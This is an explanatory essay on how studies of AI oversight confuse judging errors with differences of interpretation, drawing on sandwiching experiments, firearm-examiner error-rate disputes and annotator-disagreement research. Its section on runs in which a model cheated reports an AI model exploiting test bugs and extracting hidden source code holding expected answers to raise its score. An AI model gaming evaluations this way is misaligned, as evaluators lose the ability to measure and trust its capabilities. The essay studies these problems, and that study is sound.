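# Mistaking judging errors for differences of interpretation in studies of AI oversight

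## What a disagreement between judges can mean

In AI oversight, people or other AI models check the answers, reports and code that an AI system writes and decide what to accept. To measure how good that checking is, researchers compare a checker's verdicts with verdicts they have more reason to trust, such as a specialist's or the result of a test. When the two differ, the checker may have made a mistake, or the wording of the task may allow both verdicts. Scores record both cases as the same disagreement. Researchers who treat mistakes as differences of interpretation will overstate the checker's reliability, and they will understate it if they make the opposite error.

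### Why the judge may know less than the system

Developers use verdicts on AI outputs to catch false or harmful outputs after training, and also to train the models themselves. The best-known method for such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards the outputs people rate highly. As Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), this kind of training depends on the rater's ability to tell a good output from a bad one. When the model knows more than the rater, the ratings begin to reflect what looks right to the rater. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models *scalable oversight*.

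Someone who asks an AI system to build a website may lack the time to check the code as well as the skill. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a specification gap, where users cannot or do not spell out what they want, from a verification gap, where they cannot efficiently check what they get. Both gaps often affect the same person. The user whose loose request leaves room for several verdicts is then also the user most likely to miss a fault, which is a large part of why differences of interpretation are hard to separate from judging errors.

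Experts could do the checking instead, but they are scarce and slow. Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges, has experts write standards and label a sample of outputs, then leaves most of the work to models that apply those standards (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026). Checking can also be hard for experts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. People still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but on others they make systematic errors. Disagreements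 on that second group are hard to interpret because judges can both honestly disagree and make mistakes.

### How a sandwiching study works

Testing whether a weaker judge is good enough requires someone who knows the right verdicts. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed having experts provide them during an experiment. Researchers pick a task at which a model's ability is sandwiched between that of a less capable group of people and that of a more capable group. They then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program try to get as much out of a coding model as software engineers can. In another, people who know only one of the two languages oversee a translation model.

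Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure. Non-experts work with the model, using the method the researchers want to test, until they believe its performance is satisfactory. During this stage they may not consult the experts or use anything the experts have written. The experts then score the result. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and repeat the cycle. The aim is a method reliable enough that people could one day use it where no expert exists to check the work.

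In their own, simpler trial, participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes, and an answer key replaced the experts. On specialist exam questions, people working alone averaged 57% correct, the model's best result was 66%, and people with the model reached 75%. On questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates for experts are 90% or higher on both tasks. The results cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one participant from each group who had beaten the model unaided and so did not fit the role of weaker judge. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since even when the group's pooled answer to an exam question carried the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

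It is less clear how the participants earned the higher scores. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that people who went beyond one turn with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Longer conversations may have been more common on harder questions. But the pattern also fits participants answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer otherwise, which can raise a score without any real checking. They also ran a new experiment, in which participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

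These studies can treat a wrong answer as a mistake because each question has one right answer. Bowman and colleagues list their use of unambiguous multiple-choice questions among the limits of their results. Tasks closer to ordinary use don't have a single right answer. Zhou and colleagues tested how well non-experts could steer a model towards a requirements document for a website, and scored the document by the share of intended requirements it satisfied. In most of their tests, one language model played the non-expert and another did the scoring, though the researchers checked both against people. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the document, the score rose from 0.359 after free-form chat to 0.554 under their structured method of questioning. One of their sample requirements is "responsive design", and two competent reviewers could disagree about how much a document must include to meet it.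 A requirement that a judge marks as met or not met is called a *rubric criterion*.

### The terms

The *judge* is the person or model whose verdicts are under study, such as one of the exam participants above or one of Forum AI's automated judges. The *reference verdict* is the more trusted verdict that researchers compare the judge's verdict with. It may come from an answer key, a test, an expert or a stronger panel, and it can still be wrong.

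A *judging error* is a verdict that no reasonable reading of the task supports, given what the output contains. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) give an example in *VariErr NLI*, from a task in which people decide whether one statement follows from another. The first statement said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator wrongly answered that the second follows from the first. This was an error because the first statement gives no upper price. When the four annotators reviewed the answer and its explanation at least a month later, all of them rejected it, including the one who had written it.

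*Ambiguity* means that the task's wording has two or more distinct readings and the verdict depends on which one the judge takes. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) imagine raters deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan and answer no, while a Dutch rater may take it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. *Vagueness* means that the wording has one meaning but no exact boundary for what it covers. For example, a request for a short summary is easy to understand, but it doesn't set the number of words at which a summary stops being short.

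Guerdan and colleagues define the valid response set as all the responses that are correct under at least one reasonable interpretation of the instructions. For the Cheesehead question, the set contains both yes and no. The interpretation has to be reasonable because almost any verdict is correct under some sufficiently strange interpretation. A *defensible reading* is therefore one that the task's words and purpose support independently of the verdict it would justify. The Dutch rater's reading qualifies because the slur has a history that doesn't depend on anyone wanting to answer yes.

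An *after-the-fact excuse* is a reading adopted because it justifies a verdict already given. Suppose a rater who has never heard of the slur clicks yes by accident, hears a complaint, searches the web and then cites Dutch usage. The cited reading is the same one, and it is still defensible, but the rater found it only after giving the verdict. Showing that a task supports a reading doesn't show that the reading influenced the verdict, though the two are easy to confuse.

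### The migraine report

In an invented example, a clinic asks an AI system for a report on recent trials of a migraine drug. The report is clear and well organised, but it rests on two ten-year-old trials, whose dates it gives. The judge passes it. An expert on headache medicine fails it because the trials are not recent. The judge replies that "recent" is vague.

The reply is true. "Recent" has one meaning here, and the clinic never said how many years it covers. But the judge could have passed the report and given the same reply in either of two cases. The judge may have noticed the dates, considered what the clinic wanted the report for, and decided that ten years was recent enough for this drug. Or the judge may have read for clarity and organisation, never looked at the dates, and noticed that "recent" was vague only when the expert objected.

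The two histories could lead to different verdicts on the next report. A judge who weighs dates has some limit, even if a generous one, and would presumably fail a report that rested on trials from the 1970s. A judge who never looks at dates would pass that report too. If the study accepts the reply and attributes the verdict to vagueness, it records an *excused disagreement*. This does not count against the judge, so it lowers the measured error rate whether or not the judge looked at the dates.

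Knowing the history would still not settle whether the pass was a judging error. That depends on whether a reader who had the clinic's purpose in mind could count ten years as recent. If the clinic wants to update its prescribing and several large trials have appeared since, such a reader probably could not, and the judge erred even after weighing the dates with care. If such a reader could, the verdict can stand in both histories, although the judge who never looked at the dates was right by luck. Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead define an error as a label given for invalid reasons, which would include the lucky judge's verdict. Their definition is closer to what people want to know about a judge they plan to rely on, but applying it requires knowing the judge's reasons, which a bare verdict doesn't include.

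A model from the theory of measurement makes the difficulty more exact. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a true value plus three kinds of error:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$, $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, and $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty or ambiguity. The term $\rho_i$ represents the annotator's stable tendencies, as when an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures. The term $\sigma_{ijt}$ represents passing lapses, caused by tiredness for example, as when an annotator accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is and later rejects it.

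A single verdict gives only the left-hand side of the equation, which is the sum of the terms. The pass on the migraine report could come from the looseness of "recent", from a habit of skipping dates or from a one-off lapse in attention. Repeated verdicts from several judges can partly separate these terms. However, a judge with a settled, generous standard for "recent" and a judge who habitually ignores dates both behave consistently, so both would appear in $\rho_i$. The statistics would show that a judge differs from others in a stable way, but not whether the judge is applying a different standard or repeatedly making a mistake.

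A judge can also agree with an expert for the wrong reason. Suppose the judge had failed the migraine report for being too short. The verdict would match the expert's and earn full credit, even though the judge missed the only fault the expert found. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that oversight research has mostly tested whether judges reach the correct yes-or-no decision about a solution, and much less often whether those who reject a flawed solution have found its actual flaw. They provide a collection of worked solutions in which experts have marked the specific errors, so that researchers can compare a judge's reasons with those errors.

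The expert can also be wrong. The headache specialist may apply a five-year rule that is customary in one journal but that the clinic never mentioned. Or the specialist may wrongly assume that newer trials exist, when the report already covers the latest evidence. Some tasks also have more than one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) presents a way to test automated judges that accounts for this.

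Forum AI reports that when its trained experts applied the same written standards to the neutrality of AI answers about the news, their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The company is describing its own method. A senior expert settles individual disputes. Goldfarb and colleagues treat persistent disagreement over a standard as a frequent sign that its definition is ambiguous, and they revise it. That is often sensible, but an expert who kept making the same mistake would also produce persistent disagreement. Where experts differ at a deeper level, which the company calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The judge is then scored against a single reference verdict, and a narrow vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

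Judges can all agree and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without evidence for it. A panel of the best experts of 1880 would have failed a report that denied the aether existed, and a study of the time would have recorded an error by any judge who passed it.

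## How excusing disagreements changes the measured error rate

A study of the migraine judge would cover hundreds of outputs, and the researchers would have to decide whether to count each disagreement with the reference verdict as an error. Wrongly excusing errors lowers the published error rate and wrongly counting defensible verdicts raises it, so the two kinds of mistake partly cancel, and readers can't tell from the rate alone how many of each the researchers made.

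### The size of the bias

Suppose a judge gives verdicts on $N$ outputs. Let $A$ be the number of disagreements in which the task allows both verdicts, and $E$ the number in which the judge erred. The researchers excuse a share $s$ of the first group and a share $f$ of the second. If they sorted every case correctly, $s$ would be 1 and $f$ would be 0.

After the excuses, $(1-f)E$ judging errors and $(1-s)A$ defensible verdicts still count against the judge. If the study scores the excused cases as correct, it reports an error rate of

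$$\frac{(1-f)E + (1-s)A}{N}$$

The true rate is $E/N$, and subtracting it leaves the bias:

$$\text{reported} - \text{true} = \frac{(1-s)A - fE}{N}$$

The reported rate is too low whenever $fE$, the number of errors the researchers excuse, exceeds $(1-s)A$, the number of defensible verdicts they wrongly count as errors. The formula assumes that the judge and the reference never make the same mistake. Shared mistakes would not appear as disagreements, so the true rate would be higher than $E/N$.

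In a hypothetical example, a judge reviews 200 outputs and disagrees with the reference on 60 of them. Of these disagreements, 20 are ambiguous cases and 40 are judging errors, so the judge's true error rate is 20%. The researchers correctly excuse 18 of the 20 ambiguous cases ($s = 0.9$), but they also excuse 20 of the 40 errors ($f = 0.5$). That leaves 22 disagreements counted against the judge, and the study reports an error rate of 11%. This is just over half the true rate, even though the researchers handled nine in ten of the ambiguous cases correctly.

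They could instead drop the 38 excused cases from the study, which would still give an error rate of only 22 out of 162, or 13.6%. The rate is low because dropping these cases removes 20 errors from the numerator while reducing the denominator by 38. This seems more cautious than excusing the cases and keeping them in the study, since the judge gets no credit for them. It also slightly changes what the rate measures, from how often the judge errs to how often it errs on the remaining outputs. A study that excused all 20 ambiguous cases and no errors would report 40 out of 180, or 22.2%, if it dropped them.

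The researchers could instead count all 60 disagreements as errors and report an error rate of 30% (60 out of 200). This overstates the true rate by ten percentage points, slightly more than the nine points by which the study that reported 11% understated it. A developer who believed the 30% figure might abandon a usable judge, or retrain it to insist on one reading of tasks that allow two.

With $s$ held at 0.9, the study that scores excused cases as correct gets the right error rate only if it excuses exactly two of the 40 errors, which offset the two ambiguous cases it wrongly counts as errors. The study that drops excused cases gets the right rate if it excuses seven. In both situations, several individual cases are still in the wrong group, which matters to anyone who plans to use the sorted cases to retrain the judge.

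Excusing disagreements can also distort comparisons between judges. Suppose a second judge reviews the same outputs, including the same 20 ambiguous cases, but makes only 25 errors. If the researchers excuse a fifth of those errors, 20 remain, and adding the two ambiguous cases wrongly counted as errors again gives a reported rate of 11%. The study would rate the judges as equal, although one errs on 20% of outputs and the other on 12.5%. The same distortion can affect comparisons of a single judge over time, because training an AI system for the judge's approval can raise both $E$ and $f$.

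The researchers in the example know that they found 60 disagreements and excused 38, but they don't know $A$, $E$, $s$ or $f$. If they are sure that the 22 remaining cases are all errors, the true rate must lie between 11% (if every excuse was justified) and 30% (if none was). Reporting both ends would at least show readers how much the result depends on the excuses. To narrow the range, someone has to recheck a random sample of the excused cases. In the example, such a check would find that about 53% (20 of 38) were errors. This figure differs from $f$, which is the share of errors that the study excused and would stay at one half even if the task had produced ten times as many ambiguous cases.

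### Inconclusive answers in firearm examination

Forensic scientists have argued for years over the same choices about how to count errors, and they have counts from actual studies. A firearms examiner compares the marks on a fired bullet or cartridge case with those on items from a known gun. The examiner may report an identification (the same gun fired them), an elimination (different guns did) or "inconclusive". Researchers who set up a test know which gun fired each item, but it can be unclear whether the marks are good enough to support an answer.

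The examiner chooses "inconclusive" before learning the truth, while researchers usually excuse an AI judge's verdict after seeing that it conflicts with the reference. But both leave cases that may include failures, and someone has to decide how to count those cases in the error rate.

The largest study of this kind came from the FBI and the Ames Laboratory of the US Department of Energy. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports that 173 American examiners made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. Each comparison set held one questioned item and two items from a known gun. On average, about a third of the sets were true matches, and examiners could not assume that a questioned item had a match. The researchers deliberately made the task hard. They used steel cartridge cases, which take marks less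 readily than brass, and many of the guns had parts made one after another on the same machinery, which can leave similar marks.

Monson and colleagues count an error only when an examiner identifies items from different guns as coming from the same gun (a false positive) or eliminates items from the same gun (a false negative). They estimate the false-positive rate at 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, and the false-negative rate at 2.87% and 1.87%. These estimates come from a model that gives each examiner a separate probability of error, so they differ slightly from the raw proportions.

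The study also published its counts, so readers can recompute the raw rates under other conventions. Like the study, the table leaves out the few sets that examiners called unsuitable or didn't answer properly.

| Comparison | Inconclusive answers | Error rate if inconclusives stay in the total but are not errors | Error rate if they are dropped | Error rate if they are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
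| Bullets, different guns | 1,861 of 2,842 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Bullets, same gun | 288 of 1,405 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 1,434 of 2,835 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 339 of 1,420 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

For bullets from different guns, the highest error rate is more than ninety times the lowest, even though both are calculated from the same examiners' answers. The invented judge's rate varied by less than a factor of three. The firearm rates vary much more because examiners made very few definite mistakes (20 in that row) and gave a great many inconclusive answers.

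All three conventions have had serious users. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) finds that such studies almost always treat inconclusives as correct when computing error rates. It also reports that Collaborative Testing Services, which runs proficiency tests for crime laboratories, scored inconclusives as errors until about 1998, and that high error rates in ballistics seem to have been part of the reason for the change. The source is one expert's testimony at a trial, so the motive is uncertain. If the testimony is right, the change in scoring was an after-the-fact excuse for a whole profession's high error rates.

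The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology preferred to leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025) reproduces the council's 2016 table, which covers an earlier Ames study. For items from different guns, the study recorded 1,421 eliminations, 735 inconclusives and 22 false positives. The council divided the 22 false positives by the number of definite answers and got 1.5%. Including inconclusives in the total lowers the rate to 1.0%, and also counting them as errors raises it to 34.8%.

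Examiners can also change the denominator earlier, when they decide which items are fit to compare. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (Hendricks and Neumann, 2019) reproduces the results of a fingerprint study. For 450 matching pairs in that study, examiners rated the crime-scene print good enough for an identification but wrongly concluded that the prints didn't match. Those 450 errors are 3.9% of all the matching pairs the examiners received, 5.5% of those they chose to compare, and 7.5% of those whose crime-scene print they rated good enough for an identification. Leaving out inconclusive results as well would raise the rate to 10.9%.

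### Whether an inconclusive can be an error

Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer cannot be an error. Bullets get damaged, guns wear, and dirt or lacquer can keep a mark from forming, so some items do not carry enough information to identify or rule out a gun. An examiner who calls such an item inconclusive makes no claim about its source that could be false. They add that inconclusives protect against wrong identifications, which can help to convict an innocent person. They think grouping inconclusives with false positives would mix a serious failure with an honest report of the evidence's limits.

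Their critics reply that the low published rates are circular. Albright and Scurich (2024), in *A call for open science in forensics*, point out that well over 40% of the answers in the study were inconclusive (the counts give 46%). If examiners may set aside the comparisons they find hard, a low error rate on the rest shows mainly that they do well on the ones they find easy. Each examiner also decides privately how much similarity is enough for an identification and how little is enough for an elimination. *How to make better forensic decisions* analyzes this using signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions made from noisy evidence. The inconclusive option gives the examiner two thresholds on a scale of similarity, and any comparison that falls between them is called inconclusive. An examiner who widens the gap will make fewer recorded errors without getting better at telling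 guns apart.

There is evidence that thresholds differ between examiners. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, gave 228 examiners eight comparisons each. When the items came from different guns, some examiners often answered inconclusive and others rarely or never did. Laboratory policy also affects them. In the FBI and Ames study, 7% of examiners worked under laboratory rules against eliminating an item on the basis of its individual marks. An earlier account of the study, Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*, quotes a participant who hesitated to eliminate items despite being "very confident they were not fired in the same firearm". The participant hesitated because marks change as a gun wears, and nobody had said whether the items were fired one shot apart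 or 5,000.

That examiner had formed an opinion about the source from the marks but withheld it and answered "inconclusive", which was a reasonable response to missing background information. Other examiners may have given the same answer because the marks were useless, or because they overlooked a difference that a more careful colleague would have seen. The score sheet has one box for all these answers, or three if it separates the grades of inconclusive. Chumbley and colleagues tested how much the grades matter by counting inconclusives that leaned towards different guns as eliminations. The share of bullets from different guns that examiners judged correctly rose from 33.8% to 60.0%.

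An inconclusive answer is also, on average, evidence that the guns differ. In the data of Guyll and colleagues, examiners gave inconclusives to 323 of 900 pairs from different guns and only 59 of 911 pairs from the same gun, which makes the answer about five and a half times as likely when the guns differ. Because an inconclusive result can favour the defendant, Guyll and colleagues urge prosecutors to disclose it. The pattern is also a reason to doubt that dropping contested cases is a neutral compromise, since a study that drops inconclusives removes far more different-gun pairs than same-gun pairs.

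Part of the dispute is over what counts as scoring an answer correct. A critic said that a study of handwriting examiners described inconclusive answers as neither right nor wrong but in effect scored them as right. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that inconclusives were not errors in their false-positive and false-negative rates, but were not successes in their rates of correct answers either. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic. In the FBI and Ames study, for example, 0.7% of answers on bullets from different guns were false identifications and 33.8% were correct eliminations, so about two thirds were neither. A reader who sees only the 0.7% will probably assume that examiners were right the other 99.3% of the time, which counts the inconclusives as correct.

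Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) show in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* that a method that answers "inconclusive" to everything has false-positive and false-negative rates of zero, the same as a method that is always right. The researchers, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend publishing every type of answer for matching and non-matching items so that readers can work out whichever rate they need.

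They also propose a way to resolve the argument about error. They hold that an inconclusive can be appropriate or inappropriate, though it is neither correct nor incorrect about the source. It is appropriate if the method's written criteria for a definite answer were not met, and inappropriate if they were. A lucky identification from marks that fell short of the criteria would be correct but inappropriate. Later agreement among examiners does not show that any of them followed the method.

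This is the most useful idea in the dispute for studies of AI judges, because it ties an excuse to a standard that existed before the verdict. But the standard must be precise enough to check. The scale used in the FBI and Ames study defines one grade of inconclusive as some agreement between individual marks that is "insufficient for an identification". That phrase is vague in the same way as the clinic's "recent", so nobody can sort the study's 3,922 inconclusives into appropriate and inappropriate ones. If a tenth of the inconclusives on bullets from different guns were inappropriate, the failures in that row would rise from 20 to about 206, or 7.2%. Most of these would be failures to answer, which are less dangerous in court than false identifications.

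Some researchers have suggested letting a panel of experts decide which inconclusives were justified. Monson and colleagues object that panels can be wrong, and cite a palm-print study in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases, so a study that scored the examiners against it would have recorded 36 correct answers as errors. *Blind testing in firearms*, which reports on a quality control programme in a working laboratory, takes a middle position. An inconclusive on a test item that was meant to have a definite answer could indicate an error and needs investigating, but examiners must remain free to give it, much as a toxicologist may report that a drug was below the limit of detection. The examiner must record the reason for an inconclusive, and a second examiner then checks the decision.

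Neither camp can assume that examiners behave the same way in casework as they do in tests. Cuellar notes that inconclusives are far more common in studies than in casework. If examiners reach conclusions in casework on comparisons they would have called inconclusive in a test, the test's low error rate reflects more cautious judgments than the ones courts rely on. Khan and Carriquiry found signs that the examiners who make the most errors leave the most comparisons unanswered, so a study that ignores missing answers will also tend to underestimate the error rate.

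### Runs in which a model cheated

A recent measurement of an AI system's abilities shows the same sensitivity. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR detected cheating in a larger share of the model's attempts than for any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

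Unlike the disagreements between judges, the dispute over these runs is about whether a success obtained by forbidden means should count as a success. METR had three ways to answer that question.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
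| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The standard rule counts runs with cheating as failures, which is reasonable because a model that reads the answer has not done the task. But these runs don't show that the model would have failed if it had worked honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting them as successes may overstate it. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than a year of continuous work. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

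METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions clearly forbid a shortcut, taking it is cheating, but if they are loose, someone could argue that the model found a permitted solution. Moving even a few long runs from one row of the table to another could shift the estimate by many hours. The figures also depend on which runs METR caught, because successful cheating that went unnoticed counts as a success under all three rules.

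## How often errors hide among apparent differences of interpretation

The invented study could only narrow its judge's error rate to between 11% and 30%, because nobody knew how many of the excused cases were errors. Studies in which human annotators are the judges have investigated this question in two ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, read disputed cases themselves and listed the likely causes. They concluded that most of the disagreement came from differences in taste and loosely worded prompts. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked the annotators to explain their labels and later review the explanations, and found that errors were often hidden among the variation in labels.

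### Causes assigned by outside readers

Zhang and colleagues used two existing collections of human verdicts on pairs of AI responses. In MultiPref, four annotators say which of two responses is better, and whether it is slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores gives the preference. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this rule, annotators disputed 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2.

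The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement by reading 100 randomly chosen disputed pairs from each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to test whether they would assign the same causes. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. Agreement was moderate, and even with a shared list the researchers often assigned different causes to the same dispute.

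Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, underspecified prompts for 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses for 14% and 24%. The shares in each dataset add up to about 160% because coders could assign several causes to a pair. In one underspecified prompt, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described what such a server does, while the other behaved like one and waited for a command. Both readings are defensible, so the prompt is ambiguous in the strict sense.

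The error shares are also imprecise. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the shares come from the first 100 pairs or the later 50. Even with 100 pairs, an observed 14% is compatible with a true share from about 8% to 22%.

The study's best-known result is that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. The categories overlap, so the remaining quarter can't be read as the share due to error. For example, a pair that differs in length and also contains a false statement would appear under both causes.

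The error category also describes the responses rather than the verdicts, where judging errors occur. In one HelpSteer2 example, the prompt asks for an algorithm that finds a generator of a group of integers, and a response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Two annotators could disagree about that response because one missed the mistake, or because both saw it but disagreed about how much it mattered. Zhang and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't count them separately, so the 14% and 24% may include some verdicts that were not judging errors.

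The coding probably misses other errors. In one of the examples for length, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses run to 356 and 53 words. Suppose the longer one had falsely claimed that sterling silver never tarnishes. An annotator who overlooked the claim might prefer that response because it seemed more thorough. A coder who also overlooked it would attribute the disagreement to length, while one who caught it could list both causes but still wouldn't know whether the annotator had noticed. The researchers worked from verdicts that others had already collected, so they had to infer each annotator's reasons. Long responses contain more claims to check, so disagreements attributed to length, the most common cause on the list, are also likely to involve unnoticed mistakes. A study that excused every disagreement with a stylistic cause would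 excuse some of these errors too, which would raise $f$ in the earlier bias formula.

Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge with a widely used prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's disputed pairs, about as often as in pairs on which people agreed (73.1%). They regard this as unfair to models that serve a minority taste, and propose that general evaluations use only prompts on which people mostly agree. The proposal is sensible for matters of taste, but it would also remove disputed pairs that contain errors, which are useful for testing whether a judge notices what some people miss. If errors occur in 14% of the disputed 39% in one dataset and 24% of the disputed 24% in the other, then between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset are disputed and contain an error. The first published version of HelpSteer2 had already left out pairs with high disagreement.

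### Labels that their authors withdrew

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used four annotators, who were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, 1,933 in all, so the researchers did not have to guess at their reasons. At least a month later, the annotators saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and marked whether each one made sense for its label. The annotators wrote their explanations when they chose the labels, so they could not have been replying to later objections, though they may still have misstated what led them to the labels.

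One item shows why the second round was useful. In the first sentence, Tommy brings a picture down with great force "on his head" as "he" steps across a threshold. In the second, Tommy hurt his head doing so. The head in the first sentence could be Tommy's or another man's. Three annotators took it to be Tommy's and chose entailment, and one of them also chose neutral because it was unclear who had been hurt. The fourth chose contradiction and explained, "Tommy is not hurt but rather bad strong emotion".

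In the second round, the first three annotators accepted both entailment and neutral. Only one of them accepted the explanation for contradiction, and the annotator who wrote it rejected it. The item therefore contains a real ambiguity and, by that annotator's later judgement, a mistake. A researcher who saw only the three different labels, and noticed that "his" was ambiguous, would probably have accepted all three as reasonable interpretations. There might even have been a better reason for choosing contradiction, since Tommy need not have hurt his own head if he struck someone else. But the annotator didn't give that reason, and the procedure tests a label together with the reason given for it.

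The researchers count a label as an error only if no annotator who gave it stood by their own explanation. The 500 items had 878 distinct labels, counting a label once per item however many people chose it, and 129 of them (14.7%) were errors by this definition. More labels failed under peer review, in which an explanation passed if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it. No explanation passed for 236 labels (26.9%).

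These counts give a rough estimate of how much of the variation was error. Before the review, items had 1.76 labels on average, or 0.76 more than a single agreed label. The average fell to 1.50 once authors had withdrawn labels and to 1.28 under peer review. The authors' own judgements thus removed about a third of the apparent variation, and their peers' judgements removed nearly two thirds.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also describe 188 items (37.6%) as self-identified errors and 258 (51.6%) as rejected by peers. These cannot be counts of items with label errors as the paper defines them, because only 129 labels were errors by self-judgment and 236 by peer judgment. Both figures are consistent with a looser count of items with at least one unconfirmed explanation. Annotators did not confirm 221 of their own explanations, and peers did not confirm 332. An annotator who answered "I don't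 know" about their own earlier explanation is counted as not confirming it. The looser count also includes items where one explanation for a label was not confirmed but a second annotator confirmed their own, different explanation for it, so the label was not an error. Under the stricter definition, at most 128 items (25.6%) contain an error recognised by the annotator who made it.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

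| What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: disputed pairs with an error in a response among the causes, MultiPref | coded disputed pairs | 14% |
| The same, HelpSteer2 | coded disputed pairs | 24% |
| Weber-Genzel and colleagues: labels that no author stood by | 878 labels | 14.7% |
| Labels that peers rejected | 878 labels | 26.9% |
| Items with an explanation that its author did not confirm | 500 items | 37.6% |
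| Items with an explanation that peers did not confirm | 500 items | 51.6% |

The figures 14% and 14.7% are close only by coincidence. The first is the share of disagreements in which an AI response contained a mistake, and the second is the share of labels in which an annotator made one. Choosing between two chat responses also leaves room for taste, since someone may simply prefer short answers, while there is little room for it in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

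The studies also selected cases differently. The preference study coded a random sample of the pairs that its own annotators had disputed. The 500 sentence pairs came from an earlier collection of items on which previous annotators had disagreed, and all of them stayed in the count even where the four new annotators agreed. Both samples give some idea of what disagreements consist of, but they don't represent ordinary cases, so neither provides an error rate that a study of AI judges could use.

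### Annotators who yield and annotators who never retract

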